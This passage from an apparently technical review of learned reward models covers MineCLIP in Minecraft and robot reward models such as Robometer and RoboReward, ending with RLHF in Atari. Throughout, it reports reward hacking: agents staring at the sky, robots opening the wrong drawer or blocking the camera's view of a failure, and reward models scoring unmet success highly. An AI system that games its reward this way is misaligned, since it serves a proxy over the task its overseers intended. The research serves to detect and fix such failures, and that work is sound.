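Fan and colleagues searched the transcripts for the names of Minecraft creatures, blocks and items. Around each match they cut out a short passage of speech and 8 to 16 seconds of video, and so obtained 640,000 pairs. One network turns 16 frames from a clip into a list of numbers, v, and another turns the text into a list of the same length, t. Training is contrastive, which means that it pulls matching pairs together and pushes the rest apart. For each clip in a batch, it raises the probability of the clip's own text,

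P = exp(v · t / λ) / Σ exp(v · t′ / λ),

where the sum runs over all the texts in the batch and a small λ makes the best match stand out more. A second loss does the same in the other direction, from texts to clips. Nobody checks the pairs, so if a player talks about chickens while sorting a chest, the chest counts as a match for the chickens.

To reward an agent, MineCLIP compares the agent's last 16 frames with the task prompt, such as "hunt a cow", and with alternatives, such as "milk a cow". If P is now the probability of the task prompt among N prompts, the reward is

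r = max(P − 1/N, 0).

The reward subtracts 1/N, the probability that guessing would give, from P, so frames that fit all N prompts equally well get no reward. With four prompts, a P of 0.85 gives a reward of 0.60. When Fan and colleagues used P itself as the reward, the success rate at hunting cows fell from 83.5 percent to 0.

The formula measures only how much better the task prompt fits than the alternatives. Suppose λ is 0.01 and there are four prompts. A clear view of a chicken might have a similarity v · t of 0.30 with the chicken prompt and 0.27 with each of the others, which gives a P of 0.87. An irrelevant view with similarities of 0.13 with the chicken prompt and 0.10 with the others has the same P and earns the same reward, 0.62.

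On tasks where the game can detect success, the agents received a true success signal as well as MineCLIP's reward. On other tasks, such as digging a hole, MineCLIP provided the only reward and also evaluated the result. Its evaluations agreed almost perfectly with human labels on 200 recorded attempts per task.

### An agent that watched the sky

In *Reinforcement Learning Friendly Vision-Language Model for Minecraft*, Jiang, Yue and colleagues (2023) compared the official MineCLIP with two models of their own on eight tasks. One has MineCLIP's architecture but was trained on cleaned data. The other, CLIP4MC, also changes the training labels. For each model and task, the researchers trained four agents from different random seeds for one million steps.

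The three models did about equally well at milking cows and shearing sheep, and differed modestly at fighting spiders and zombies. They differed more on the four hunts, in which the animal runs away after a hit. The table gives success rates in percent, with standard errors.

| Task | Official MineCLIP | Same architecture, cleaned data | CLIP4MC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hunt a cow | 11.6 ± 11.1 | 17.3 ± 10.6 | 39.8 ± 2.5 |
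| Hunt a sheep | 28.5 ± 16.7 | 33.0 ± 18.1 | 45.9 ± 7.2 |
| Hunt a pig | 1.5 ± 0.6 | 14.1 ± 10.6 | 30.6 ± 8.4 |
| Hunt a chicken | 0.0 ± 0.0 | 15.3 ± 10.6 | 26.1 ± 3.5 |

On the chicken hunt, the agent trained with the official model tended to keep looking at the sky. Jiang and colleagues take this as a sign that looking at the sky earned a high reward, but they do not report how high it was.

Some of the standard errors are very large. The 15.3 percent is only 1.4 standard errors above zero, and four runs at 0, 0, 16 and 45 percent would give about the same mean and standard error. CLIP4MC's 26.1 percent is clearly above zero but not clearly above 15.3. Jiang and colleagues also gave their own two models an advantage over the official model by picking the versions that worked best in reinforcement learning.

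These agents could have earned more reward by making a kill than by watching the sky. A kill earned 100, while the MineCLIP reward, multiplied by 0.1, added less than 0.1 per step. With the experiment's discount factor of 0.99, a 500-step episode of top scores is worth just under 10 at the start, and a kill at step 100 is worth about 37. But like Chang and colleagues' kitchen robot, the agent has only the learned score to follow until its first success.

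The zero in the table is weak evidence of exploitation, because the task is hard enough that an agent usually fails even without a misleading reward. In Jiang and Lu (2024), *Visual Grounding for Object-Level Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, agents trained on the success signal alone killed the chicken in 0.5 percent of episodes, and agents that also received the MineCLIP reward killed it in 0.0 percent. The habit of looking at the sky is stronger evidence, because an agent with no reason to prefer one view over another would be unlikely to develop it.

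### The same score near and far

MineCLIP also has a problem when the agent does look at the animal. Jiang and colleagues found that the reward is similarly high whether a visible target is near or far. Earlier, in *Open-World Multi-Task Control Through Goal-Aware Representation Learning and Adaptive Horizon Prediction*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2023) found that their agents trained with MineCLIP succeeded in at most 1 percent of attempts to collect wood, hunt a cow or hunt a sheep. They suspected that the cause was a reward that did not rise consistently as the agent approached its target. Jiang and Lu report that such agents tend to stare at the animal from a distance.

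The narration probably explains this. A player may talk about a chicken that is ten blocks away or right in front of the camera, and both clips count as matches. This is an error on the training data, as it was with the frames of the hand at the drawer.

Fan and colleagues had seen agents stare at objects that do not move, such as a portal. For tasks involving such objects, they used the change in probability, Pₜ − Pₜ₋₁, as the reward instead. As with DiTaR's reward, an agent gains nothing by holding the same view. This version worked better for static objects, but agents trained with it never managed to hunt a cow.

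The result for digging a hole was more ambiguous. Jiang and Lu found that an agent trained with MineCLIP's reward tended to dig out one block, then stand beside the shallow hole and look at it. They consider this a reasonable reading of "dig a hole", and the prompt does not specify a depth.

### Rewards that grow as the agent approaches

CLIP4MC uses the size of the animal in the picture as a stand-in for progress. Jiang and colleagues adapted MineCLIP's image network to estimate which parts of a frame show the object named in the transcript, and drew a box around them. If the box is small, training sometimes swaps the clip with a random one from the batch, which leaves the text with the wrong video. The chance of a swap is

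P_swap = 0.5 × max(1 − A / 0.02, 0),

where A is the share of the image inside the box. A chicken that fills 2 percent of the image or more is never swapped, while one that fills 1 percent is swapped a quarter of the time. The network therefore sees sentences about chickens matched less reliably with distant chickens, and learns to give those views a lower score. Jiang and colleagues had first tried giving such pairs less weight in training, but the network still separated matches from mismatches just as sharply.

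Over 5,000 steps of the cow hunt, CLIP4MC's reward had a correlation of 0.81 with the logarithm of the cow's size (after adding a small constant to the size). The correlation was 0.66 for the model trained on cleaned data alone and 0.62 for the official model.

Jiang and Lu compute a reward directly from the image, without retraining MineCLIP. To get this focal reward, they divide the image into patches and mark each patch m = 1 if it seems to show the target and m = 0 if not. They then average m × k over all patches, where the weight k is 1 at the centre of the view and falls to about a third at the middle of each edge. On a grid of 10 by 16 patches, the reward is about 0.012 when a chicken covers two patches near the centre and about 0.11 when it covers 20.

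With this reward plus the success signal, agents succeeded in hunting a cow in 71.3 percent of episodes and a chicken in 29.5 percent. With the MineCLIP reward, the success rates were 3.8 and 0.0 percent. The weighting toward the centre matters when several animals are nearby. In a test with two cows, removing the weighting cut success from 67.0 to 14.5 percent, though the results varied widely between runs. Jiang and Lu suggest that the unweighted reward encourages an agent to keep both animals in view instead of approaching one.

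They also checked the rewards against the true distance to the animal. For the chicken, the rank correlation was −0.84 for the focal reward and −0.54 for MineCLIP's, where −1 means the reward always rises as the distance falls. MineCLIP's reward was therefore still informative on the steps they sampled. But they treated an animal out of sight as infinitely far away, so part of the correlation may come only from the reward rising when a chicken comes into view. Like Tien and colleagues' robot-arm reward, MineCLIP's could order most states sensibly and still be badly wrong about the states an agent learns to seek out.

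### Whether the sky was in the data

Jiang and colleagues attribute the agent's staring at the sky to transcripts that were badly matched to the video. If enough players talked about chickens while the screen showed the sky, the official model could have learned to associate the two. The model's error would then be on the training data, which the agent would not have left.

The better result with cleaned data fits this explanation but does not establish it, because the cleaning both removed clips that matched their transcripts poorly and favoured clips in which the named object looks large. Jiang and colleagues trained another model without the preference for large objects. On the cow hunt it reached 12.1 percent, about the same as the official model's 11.6 percent, with errors of more than 11 percentage points on both. They did not report how this model did on the chicken hunt.

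Nobody measured how common sky views are in the training clips. Jiang and Lu list both "sky" and "chicken" among the characteristic words of the YouTube subtitles, so players do mention the sky, but this doesn't show how often it fills the screen.

The agents' clips may also have been unfamiliar to MineCLIP regardless of what they showed. MineCLIP's training frames are up to a second apart, while the agent's 16 frames come from consecutive game steps. Fan and colleagues noticed that jerky camera movements made an agent's clips unlike smooth human play and badly degraded the reward, so they added a penalty for abrupt changes of action. Jiang and colleagues left this penalty out, and their agents turned the camera 30 degrees at a time. An empty sky looks much the same however the camera jerks, so it may have been one of the few smooth views available.

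A third possible cause is the choice of prompts. If the alternatives all describe other tasks with animals, they may all fit the sky poorly, and the chicken prompt only has to fit slightly better to produce a high reward. The focal reward is less prone to this error because it compares each patch with about 70 other words, including "sky", and ignores the patch if one of them fits better than the target.

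To decide between these explanations, a researcher could record the sky-gazing agent's clips, confirm that they receive more reward than clips of a chicken, and look for similar clips in the training set. If there are many and their transcripts mention chickens, the transcripts explain the reward. If there are hardly any, the agent has left the training data. If there are many but their transcripts are about other things, the most likely cause is the choice of prompts, and adding "look at the sky" to the alternatives should remove the reward. Counting similar clips is safer here than Kang and colleagues' classifier test, which could mark the sky views as unfamiliar merely because they all look alike.

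The official set of 640,000 clips is not public. Jiang and colleagues trained a model on a random sample of the same size from the larger public database. If their model also leads agents to watch the sky, the sample could be used in place of the official set.

### Matching text is a different skill

A video-text model is usually tested on retrieval, which means finding the right text for a clip or the right clip for a text. Jiang and colleagues found that the model trained without the preference for large objects was slightly better at retrieval, ranking the right clip first for 14.1 percent of texts, compared with 13.1 percent for the model trained on the fully cleaned data. After half a million steps of the cow hunt, however, its agents succeeded 0.7 percent of the time, compared with 15.6 percent for the other model's agents. By one million steps the rates were 12.1 and 17.3 percent,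 a difference well within the errors, and on shearing sheep the model that was better at retrieval was slightly ahead. The results are too noisy to show that better retrieval makes a worse reward, but there is no sign that it makes a better one. Retrieval requires telling which animal is in a clip, while a hunting agent also needs to tell whether the animal is five blocks away or two.

In *VLM-AR3L*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested that finer skill by having MineCLIP choose which of two images was closer to the goal. It chose correctly for 39 to 56 percent of the 100 pairs in each of four tasks, where guessing would average 50 percent. The test is a little unfair to MineCLIP, which was trained on 16-frame clips, not single images.

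Even with the same released model, success at hunting a cow has varied enormously:

| Study | Success rate | Training conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Fan and colleagues | 83.5% | Self-imitation and smoothed actions |
| Cai and colleagues | At most 1% | More searching for the animal |
| Jiang and colleagues | 11.6% | No self-imitation or smoothing |
| Jiang and Lu | 3.8% | No self-imitation or smoothing |
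| Chen and colleagues | 9% | No self-imitation |

Self-imitation stores an agent's successful and high-scoring attempts and trains the policy to copy them. The policy can then learn from one lucky kill many times, which probably helps the agent learn to hunt before it settles into staring. The studies also differ in other ways, including episode length and the weight given to the MineCLIP reward, so the table cannot show how much of the gap is due to self-imitation.

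## Robot reward models trained on large video collections

MineCLIP can score any Minecraft task that a user describes in words. Robot researchers want a similar model for physical tasks, one that takes a video of a robot and an instruction, such as "open the middle drawer", and outputs a score. Two such models appeared in early 2026. *RoboReward* (Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2026) presents a model that grades a whole attempt, and *Robometer* (Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) presents one that scores every frame. Both groups started from a vision-language model, a network already trained on large amounts of images and text, and released their models for others to use on new tasks.

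### Where the labels come from

At the end of an attempt, RoboReward scores it from 1 (no progress) to 5 (task complete). Most of its 45,000 training examples come from Open X-Embodiment, a public collection of demonstrations by many kinds of robots. Lee and colleagues gave every full demonstration a 5. To create examples of failure, they cut some videos short and paired others with the wrong instruction. For example, a language model might propose "clean the pot on the stove" for a video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot. A vision-language model then filtered out doubtful examples. The human labels come from RoboArena, a project in which people test robot policies and grade each attempt.

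For each frame of a video, Robometer estimates the robot's progress, from 0 to 1, and the probability that the task is complete. Given two videos, it also estimates which one shows the task done better. Its training set contains more than a million recordings of people and of 21 kinds of robots, including many failures. In an expert video of T frames, frame t gets a progress label of t/T, so the label depends only on the frame's position in the video, as in the frame-order methods described earlier. Most failed recordings have no progress labels, and Robometer learns from them only through comparisons between videos.

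| Source of labels | RoboReward | Robometer |
|---|---|---|
| People | RoboArena scores | RoboArena scores |
| Video timing | None directly | Progress in expert videos; success at the last frame |
| Known outcomes | A 5 for every demonstration | A success ranks above a failure at the same task |
| Synthetic | New instructions for old videos; shortened videos | Videos paired with another task's instruction; partly reversed videos |

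A reward model can put the frames of a successful video in order and still be bad at recognizing failure. Liang and colleagues trained a version of their model on progress labels alone, without the comparisons. Its scores rose through successful videos almost as steadily as the full model's, with a correlation with time of 0.93 against 0.94. But it was much worse at ranking failed, partial and successful attempts at the same task. Its agreement with the correct ranking was 0.31, compared with 0.64 for the full model, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance.

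Both models have helped real robots learn. With RoboReward as the reward, a robot arm went from 5 to 50 percent success at moving a toy monkey onto a towel, and from 10 to 80 percent at opening a drawer. When a person gave the rewards instead, the arm reached 75 and 90 percent. Liang and colleagues compared the two models on another robot, which started at 20 percent and reached 85 percent with Robometer and 55 percent with RoboReward. They found that RoboReward often gave its top score when the robot picked up the wrong object, which ended the attempt early and reinforced the mistake.

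In three simulated tasks, Lee and colleagues found a correlation of 0.83 between a reward model's accuracy on recorded attempts and the success of the policy trained on it. They concluded that accuracy on recordings is a useful guide to whether a reward model is good enough before training a policy on it.

### Opening the wrong drawer

In *CRITICHACK*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) found a failure that this guide misses. They told a simulated robot to open the middle drawer of a cabinet whose upper drawer was already partly open. An attempt succeeded if the middle drawer ended at least 54 millimetres open. An attempt that fell short of this counted as a wrong-object failure if the robot pulled the upper drawer more than 20 millimetres further out.

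The starting policy had learned from demonstrations and had never trained on a learned reward. It succeeded in 17.2 percent of 512 test attempts and opened the wrong drawer in 14.1 percent. Luo and colleagues then trained it by reinforcement learning for 5,040 attempts. The reward was the probability that the task was complete, as estimated by Robometer at the last of eight frames. Robometer stayed frozen throughout. The simulator provided the position of every drawer, so they could measure what the robot did. For comparison, they trained the same policy on the simulator's measure of how far the middle drawer had opened.

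| Reward used in training | Runs | Change in success (points) | Change in wrong-drawer failures (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robometer | 5 | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| RoboReward-8B | 3 | +5.9 | +11.6 |
| Robometer's published recipe | 3 | +5.7 | +11.1 |
| Simulator's completion signal | 5 | +13.9 | +1.6 |

The figures have margins of error of 3 to 5 points, so the 1.6-point rise in wrong-drawer failures in the last row could be chance, but the rises in the other rows are too large for that. All five Robometer runs increased both successes and wrong-drawer failures, so an engineer who tracked only the success rate would have seen the policy improving and missed the increase in these failures.

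The third row uses the method that Liang and colleagues recommend for training robots. The robot loses a point at every step, earns back part of it for predicted progress, and finishes as soon as the estimated probability of success passes 0.6. In a related set of drawer attempts, 89 percent of wrong-drawer failures reached that threshold but only 73 percent of successes did, and the wrong-drawer failures tended to reach it sooner.

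The same thing happened when Luo and colleagues ran the simulation-trained policies on a real robot arm and cabinet, with no further training and 120 trials per condition.

| Policy | Success | Wrong drawer |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| Trained on Robometer | 17.5% | 24.2% |
| Trained on the completion signal | 20.0% | 10.0% |

In videos of the starting policy's trials on the physical robot, Robometer scored wrong-drawer failures higher on average (0.59) than successes (0.34).

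### Why the accuracy check missed it

The AUROC, or area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is a common measure of how well a score separates successes from failures. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen success scores higher than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting as half. A value of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is no better than guessing.

On the starting policy's attempts, Robometer's AUROC for successes against all failures was 0.850, which looks good. Against wrong-drawer failures alone it was 0.539, barely better than guessing. The two figures are compatible because wrong-drawer failures were rare. Of the 424 failures, 72 involved the wrong drawer. In most of the other 352 the robot achieved little, and Robometer's AUROC against those was 0.914. The overall figure is the weighted average of the two:

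(72/424) × 0.539 + (352/424) × 0.914 ≈ 0.850.

If Robometer had scored every wrong-drawer failure above every success, its AUROC on those failures would have been 0, but its overall AUROC would still have been about 0.76. An accuracy test on recorded attempts weights each kind of failure by its share of the recordings. Reinforcement learning changes those shares by making high-scoring failures more common.

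Luo and colleagues found an even clearer mismatch with a second starting policy, which had already trained on learned rewards. Across 20,992 attempts by that policy and its successors, the AUROC was 0.813 against all failures but 0.372 against wrong-drawer failures, which is worse than guessing. Of the 16 attempts that Robometer scored highest, 13 opened the wrong drawer.

### How training reweights what a policy already does

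A short formula explains why both outcomes rose. Suppose training uses the KL penalty described earlier and maximizes

E[r] − b × KL(q, p),

where p is the probability of each possible attempt under the starting policy, q is its probability under the new one, and b is the weight of the penalty. At the best q, moving a little probability from one attempt to another cannot help. That requires r − b ln(q/p) to be the same for every attempt, which gives

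q = p × exp(r/b) / Z,

where Z is the number that makes the new probabilities add up to 1. In other words, training multiplies the probability of each attempt by exp(r/b) and then rescales. A smaller b means a weaker penalty and more optimization pressure.

In a hypothetical example, a policy succeeds with probability 0.17, acts on the wrong object with probability 0.14, and fails in some other way with probability 0.69. The reward model scores these outcomes 0.8, 0.75 and 0.2, respectively, and b is 0.5.

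| Outcome | Starting probability | exp(r/b) | Product | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 0.17 | 4.95 | 0.84 | 0.34 |
| Wrong object | 0.14 | 4.48 | 0.63 | 0.25 |
| Other failure | 0.69 | 1.49 | 1.03 | 0.41 |

Success doubles and wrong-object failures nearly double, even though the reward model correctly ranks success higher, while low-scoring failures become rarer. When the penalty is strong, any outcome that scores above the policy's average, here 0.38, becomes more common. Wrong-object failures score above that average because most of what the policy does scores even lower.

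The result under more pressure depends on which of the two top outcomes scores higher. The next table shows the same calculation for smaller values of b, first with the scores above and then with the scores for "success" and "wrong object" swapped.

| b | Success / wrong object | Success / wrong object, scores swapped |
|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 0.17 / 0.14 | 0.17 / 0.14 |
| 0.5 | 0.34 / 0.25 | 0.31 / 0.28 |
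| 0.1 | 0.66 / 0.33 | 0.42 / 0.57 |
| 0.02 | 0.94 / 0.06 | 0.09 / 0.91 |

When the reward ranks success slightly above the mistake, the mistake eventually dies out, but only after becoming more than twice as common. When the ranking is reversed, success first rises and then collapses, as true reward does in overoptimized language models. Luo and colleagues saw such a collapse in a simpler experiment, where the policy could only choose among 24 fixed noise patterns that determined how the robot moved. In one run, successes fell from 12 to 4 out of 64 attempts, while wrong-drawer failures rose from 8 to 54. In another, successes fell from 10 to 4 and wrong-drawer failures rose from 14 to 53.

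The formula also fits the main experiment fairly well. Luo and colleagues reweighted the starting policy's 512 attempts by exp(r/b), choosing b so that the average reward rose as much as it had in training. This predicted increases of 9.7 points in success and 7.2 points in wrong-drawer failures. The measured increases over eight Robometer runs, including three later repeats, were 10.0 and 10.2 points. The prediction is approximate because reweighting old attempts cannot account for new behaviour that training may create.

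### No long journey was needed

The starting policy already opened the wrong drawer in about one attempt in seven, so training only had to make that mistake more common. The spinning robot arm, by contrast, reached a new state, with speeds missing from its data. A small shift in the policy is enough to make an existing mistake more common. In the invented example with b = 0.5, the KL divergence between the new outcome probabilities and the old ones is only 0.16 nats.

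Policies trained on Robometer also moved about as far from their starting point as those trained on the completion signal. Luo and colleagues measured the KL divergence between each trained policy and its starting point at every decision the robot made, and found averages of 2.46 nats for Robometer and 2.33 for the completion signal. Two policies can move about equally far from the same start and make very different mistakes. Keeping a policy close to its start therefore slows this failure but does not prevent it. In runs from the second starting policy, wrong-drawer failures had already risen by 0.7 points at the first checkpoint, at 0.46 nats per decision, and the increase reached 3.8 points at 2.15 nats.

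It is unclear whether these attempts were off-distribution for the reward model, because Luo and colleagues did not measure how often Robometer's training recordings show a robot doing the right thing to the wrong object. They also rescored 3,584 drawer attempts under different instructions. The score clearly depended on the kind of task, but hardly on which drawer the instruction named. Attempts that had opened the middle drawer fell from an average of 0.68 to 0.01 when the instruction was "pick up the cup". With "open the top drawer", the same attempts averaged 0.75, while attempts that had opened the top drawer averaged 0.60.

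A likely reason is how Robometer was trained. Its wrong-instruction examples pair recordings of two different tasks, and most such pairs probably differ in the action, the objects and the room. A network can judge these pairs correctly without learning which of three similar drawers an instruction means. If so, a wrong rule also fit the training data, as in the grid world. Luo and colleagues recommend adding training examples in which a robot performs the same action on another object in the same scene.

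RoboReward's training comes closer to this because it pairs one video with several instructions, some of them near misses, but the model had the same fault. When the instruction was "open the top drawer", it gave an average score of 4.91 to attempts that opened the middle drawer and 4.83 to those that opened the top one. This may be because few of its synthetic instructions required telling similar objects apart by position.

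### A prediction about coloured cubes

Luo and colleagues set up a second task and wrote down what they expected before training, because a prediction is more convincing than an explanation found afterwards. The robot had to stack a bright red cube on a wooden block, with a second cube nearby as a decoy. The starting policy mostly chose a cube by its position, whatever its colour. A wrong stack therefore took the place of a correct one, and the outcome depended on which of the two scored higher.

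Robometer gave higher scores to stacks made with the cube from one of the two positions. When the decoy was nearly the same red as the target, stacks made with a decoy from the higher-scoring position scored 0.67 on average, while stacks made with a target from the other position scored 0.55. Luo and colleagues predicted that wrong stacks would increase in this arrangement, and their share rose from 20 to 69 percent. Training on the true outcome eliminated wrong stacks.

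Swapping the cubes put the target in the favoured position. A correct stack then scored 0.73 and a wrong one 0.52. Wrong stacks were predicted not to increase, and they fell from 18 percent to zero. In a third arrangement, the decoy returned to the favoured position but was blue in half of the attempts. Robometer gave blue stacks very low scores. Because the policy chose one position for both colours, these low scores outweighed the advantage that the near-red decoy had over the target. Wrong stacks again fell from 18 percent to zero, as predicted. Success reached 88 percent in the second arrangement and 84 percent in the third.

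The same reward model led to a serious failure in one arrangement and an excellent policy in another, although the arrangements differed only in the positions of two cubes. Measuring the reward model's accuracy alone could not have distinguished the two cases, because the outcome also depends on what the starting policy does.

### Checking a reward before training on it

The same reasoning gives a test that needs no reinforcement learning:

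1. Run the starting policy and record its attempts.
2. Label each attempt as a success, a wrong-object failure or another failure.
3. Score all the attempts with the reward model.
4. Compare the average score of the wrong-object failures with that of the attempts they could replace. If it is higher, expect training to make them more common.

Luo and colleagues used between 120 and 512 attempts for the test, compared with 5,040 for one training run. In a simulator, the labels for these attempts come from the positions of the objects, and on a physical robot, a person can label the videos. The test predicted correctly in all nine of their studies, and in seven of them they made the prediction before training.

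Step 4 requires some judgement about which attempts to compare a mistake with. In the drawer task, a wrong-drawer attempt can replace any other attempt, so its score is compared with the overall average. In the stacking task, wrong stacks are compared only with correct stacks. Using the overall average there would have given a false alarm after the swap. Wrong stacks scored 0.52, above the overall average of 0.34, but training removed them. The test covers only mistakes that someone has thought to label and that the starting policy already makes.

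If the test finds a problem, the reward has to change. Subtracting the score the attempt would get under the instruction "open the top drawer" made the reward worse. Attempts at the middle drawer score so highly under both instructions that the difference ranked wrong-drawer failures above successes. Luo and colleagues got better results by multiplying Robometer's score by the output of a small classifier, which they trained on 384 attempts with outcome labels from the simulator. From the second starting policy, this reward raised success by 15.5 points without increasing wrong-drawer failures. But the classifier needs labels for each new task, which a general reward model is supposed to make unnecessary.

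Their main fix needs no labels. After each attempt, the simulator returns every object the instruction does not name to its starting position, re-renders the eight frames, and passes them to Robometer. If the robot pulled out the upper drawer when the instruction named another, the new frames show the upper drawer in its original position, so little seems to have happened. This lowered the average score of wrong-drawer failures from 0.61 to 0.19, while the average for successes fell only from 0.64 to 0.61.

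| Task and reward | Score of wrong-object failures | Score of attempts they could replace | Alarm | Wrong-object rate before → after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drawer, Robometer | 0.61 | 0.32 | Yes | 14% → 25% |
| Drawer, RoboReward-8B | 0.95 | 0.79 | Yes | 14% → 26% |
| Drawer, redrawn frames | 0.19 | 0.27 | No | 14% → 16% |
| Stacking, decoy favoured | 0.67 | 0.55 | Yes | 20% → 69% |
| Stacking, target favoured | 0.52 | 0.73 | No | 18% → 0% |
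| Stacking, decoy favoured, redrawn frames | 0.01 | 0.55 | No | 20% → 0% |

The redrawn frames raised success in the drawer task by 14.1 points, about as much as the simulator's completion signal did. In the stacking arrangement that had gone wrong, success rose from 19 to 82 percent. On the physical robot, the new drawer policies opened the wrong drawer in 10.8 percent of trials, compared with 24.2 percent for the Robometer policies, and succeeded about as often. Redrawing the frames without moving anything back did not help, so the improvement came from the reset.

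A simpler rule, which gave no reward if any unnamed object had moved more than a millimetre, failed. Of the starting policy's 88 successes, 85 had nudged another drawer at least that far, and training on this rule cut the number of successes to 25. The full repair avoids this problem, but it needs a simulator that can reset single objects and a list of the objects named in the instruction. A robot training in the real world cannot undo part of what it did and has no second set of frames.

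### Reward hacking and rewards too weak to learn from

The drawer policy began with some skill, but Schroeder, Weng and colleagues (2026), in *SOLE-R1*, studied the harder case of a robot that starts with random movements and learns only from a reward model. Their own model, also called SOLE-R1, writes a short explanation of what has changed in the video and then estimates progress. It was trained on about 41,000 videos. The progress labels come from measured distances between the gripper, the object and the goal in simulated videos, and from video timing in real ones, with some stretches reversed to show progress being undone.

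For each task, Schroeder and colleagues compared perceived success with true success. Perceived success is the highest progress score from the reward model during an attempt, averaged over attempts, and true success is the same average for the real reward. They call a failure reward hacking if perceived success is high and true success is low. If both are low, they call it signal-limited, meaning that the reward model correctly gives the attempts low scores, but the scores are too flat or noisy for the robot to learn how to improve. A poor success rate alone does not show which kind of failure occurred, as was the case for the fixed goal classifiers.

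Robots trained with rewards from general-purpose 2025 models, such as GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, failed mainly through reward hacking. Failures with SOLE-R1 were more often signal-limited. Schroeder and colleagues reviewed 100 attempts by hand and gave each failure one main cause. The table shows each cause's share of the failures.

| Main cause of failure | SOLE-R1 | GPT-5 | Gemini 3 Pro | Gemini Robotics-ER |
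|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reported a success that had not happened | 9% | 42% | 38% | 35% |
| Missed a brief event, such as first contact | 34% | 14% | 17% | 19% |
| Could not tell an object's state from the view | 29% | 11% | 13% | 15% |
| Relied on appearances, such as a gripper near a handle | 15% | 18% | 20% | 21% |
| Other | 13% | 15% | 12% | 10% |

The first row is the closest to a rate of reward hacking for each model, but it gives a share of reviewed failures, not of all attempts or tasks. The 100 attempts were spread over all the methods, so each column covers few cases. The gap between 9 percent and 35 percent or more is still large, and it matches the comparison of perceived and true success.

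Despite its caution, SOLE-R1 enabled robots to learn 24 of 40 tasks to at least 50 percent success, compared with 7 for GPT-5. With Robometer and RoboReward, success from a random start was near zero on almost every task outside the MetaWorld benchmark.

Schroeder and colleagues also retrained their model with parts of its data missing. Without the explanations, failures became more signal-limited. When they removed real failures and trained the model only on expert videos and partly reversed copies of them, reward hacking rose substantially, with robots learning to hover near the target object or block the camera's view of a failure. This is fairly direct evidence that gaps in the training data cause exploitation, because the robots, tasks and learning method stayed the same. The reversed videos did not fill the gap because they contain only states that the expert passed through.

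The two-way division would not have detected the drawer failure. In that case, Robometer's average score rose by 0.137 and true success also rose, so the policy would have looked like a partial success. Luo and colleagues saw the problem only when they counted a particular mistake separately.

### Progress scores that rise while the robot stalls

Another weakness of labels based on video timing is that they rise even when the robot makes no progress. If a robot waits from frame 40 to frame 60 of a 100-frame video, the labels rise from 0.4 to 0.6 although nothing has changed. If the robot drops a cup at frame 60 and spends the next 20 frames picking it up again, the labels keep rising. In *Event2Reward*, Nie, Fan and colleagues (2026) argue that a model trained this way may reward a robot for stalling or even for undoing its progress.

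Their remedy relies on comparisons within a single attempt. Nobody can say exactly how much progress remains after a robot drops a cup, but it is clearly less than just before. Starting from nearly 100,000 recordings of real robots, they marked the moments at which progress stalled, went backwards or recovered. A language model and human annotators did this separately, and reviewers settled the disagreements. For a cup that falls and is later picked up again, the loss is

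[p − min(p_before, p_after) + m]²,

counted only when the expression in brackets is positive. Here p is the predicted progress while the cup is down, p_before and p_after are the predictions before the fall and after the recovery, and m is a margin. If the model predicts 0.65 while the cup is down, 0.60 before the fall and 0.62 afterwards, a margin of 0.05 gives a loss of 0.01. The loss disappears once the prediction falls to 0.55. For a stall, the training instead keeps the prediction close to its value when the stall began. Ordinary successful videos still get labels from the clock.

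Nie and colleagues tested three versions of the model on 46 simulated attempts in which the robot lost ground and never recovered. The version trained on timing alone correctly gave the later states lower progress in 41.6 percent of comparisons. Adding the new comparisons to the training raised this to 54.5 percent, which still left almost half wrong. A version trained only on the comparisons did best, at 58.9 percent, but its predictions for a whole attempt varied by just 0.002 on average, which is too little to guide a robot. The tests did not measure how often timing-based scores rise during a stall, so that part of the argument rests on how the labels work.

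The improvement still clearly helped learning. The robot's reward was the true task reward plus γp′ − p, where p and p′ are the predicted progress before and after a step. If a robot drops a cup and predicted progress rises from 0.60 to 0.65 when it should fall to 0.20, the robot gains about 0.05 instead of losing 0.40. Because this is potential-based shaping, a wrong prediction should slow learning without changing the best policy. On four simulated tasks, average success during training was 36.7 percent with the combined version and 19.6 percent with timing alone. Adding Robometer-style comparisons between whole attempts gave 19.4 percent, no better than timing alone, perhaps because knowing that an attempt failed does not show when it went wrong.

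Nie and colleagues also compared their full model with Robometer on four sets of ten simulated tasks, after adapting both to the same 200 recordings from each set.

| Task set | True task reward only | With Robometer | With Event2Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 36.8% | 34.0% | 46.9% |
| Object | 47.4% | 60.6% | 72.2% |
| Goal | 66.4% | 56.4% | 76.3% |
| Long tasks | 26.8% | 40.9% | 54.6% |

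Robometer's progress score helped on two sets and lowered success by ten points on the Goal set. After 30 minutes of training on real robots, average success on three precise insertion tasks was 37.8 percent with Robometer and 60.0 percent with Event2Reward. Adapting the model to each task required ten recordings, five of them flawed, and about a minute for a person to mark where the flawed ones went wrong.

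## Overoptimization of rewards learned from human comparisons

Most of the rewards described so far were learned from recordings made before the agent began to train. A person can also watch the agent practise and judge what it does, most simply by picking the better of two attempts. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a reward on such choices. It began in games and became a standard part of training language models, where researchers have measured in detail how true reward rises and then falls as a policy optimizes a learned reward.

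### Choosing between clips of a game

Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, trained agents on nine Atari games. An annotator sees two clips of the agent's play, each about 1.7 seconds long, and says which is better, that they are equally good, or that they can't be compared. A network assigns a reward to each screen, and the formula T-REX uses for ranked gameplay turns the totals of two clips into a probability that the annotator prefers one of them. The procedure is a loop:

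1. Start the policy off by imitating human demonstrations, and collect 500 comparisons of its play.
2. Fit the reward network to all the comparisons so far.
3. Train the policy on that reward for 100,000 steps.
4. Take new clips from the resulting play, ask the annotator to compare them, and go back to step 2.

A full run lasts 50 million steps and uses 6,800 comparisons, which take an annotator about nine hours. The compared clips make up less than 1 percent of the agent's experience. In most experiments, a program replaced the annotator and chose between clips by their true game reward, the same measure Ibarz and colleagues used to judge the agents.

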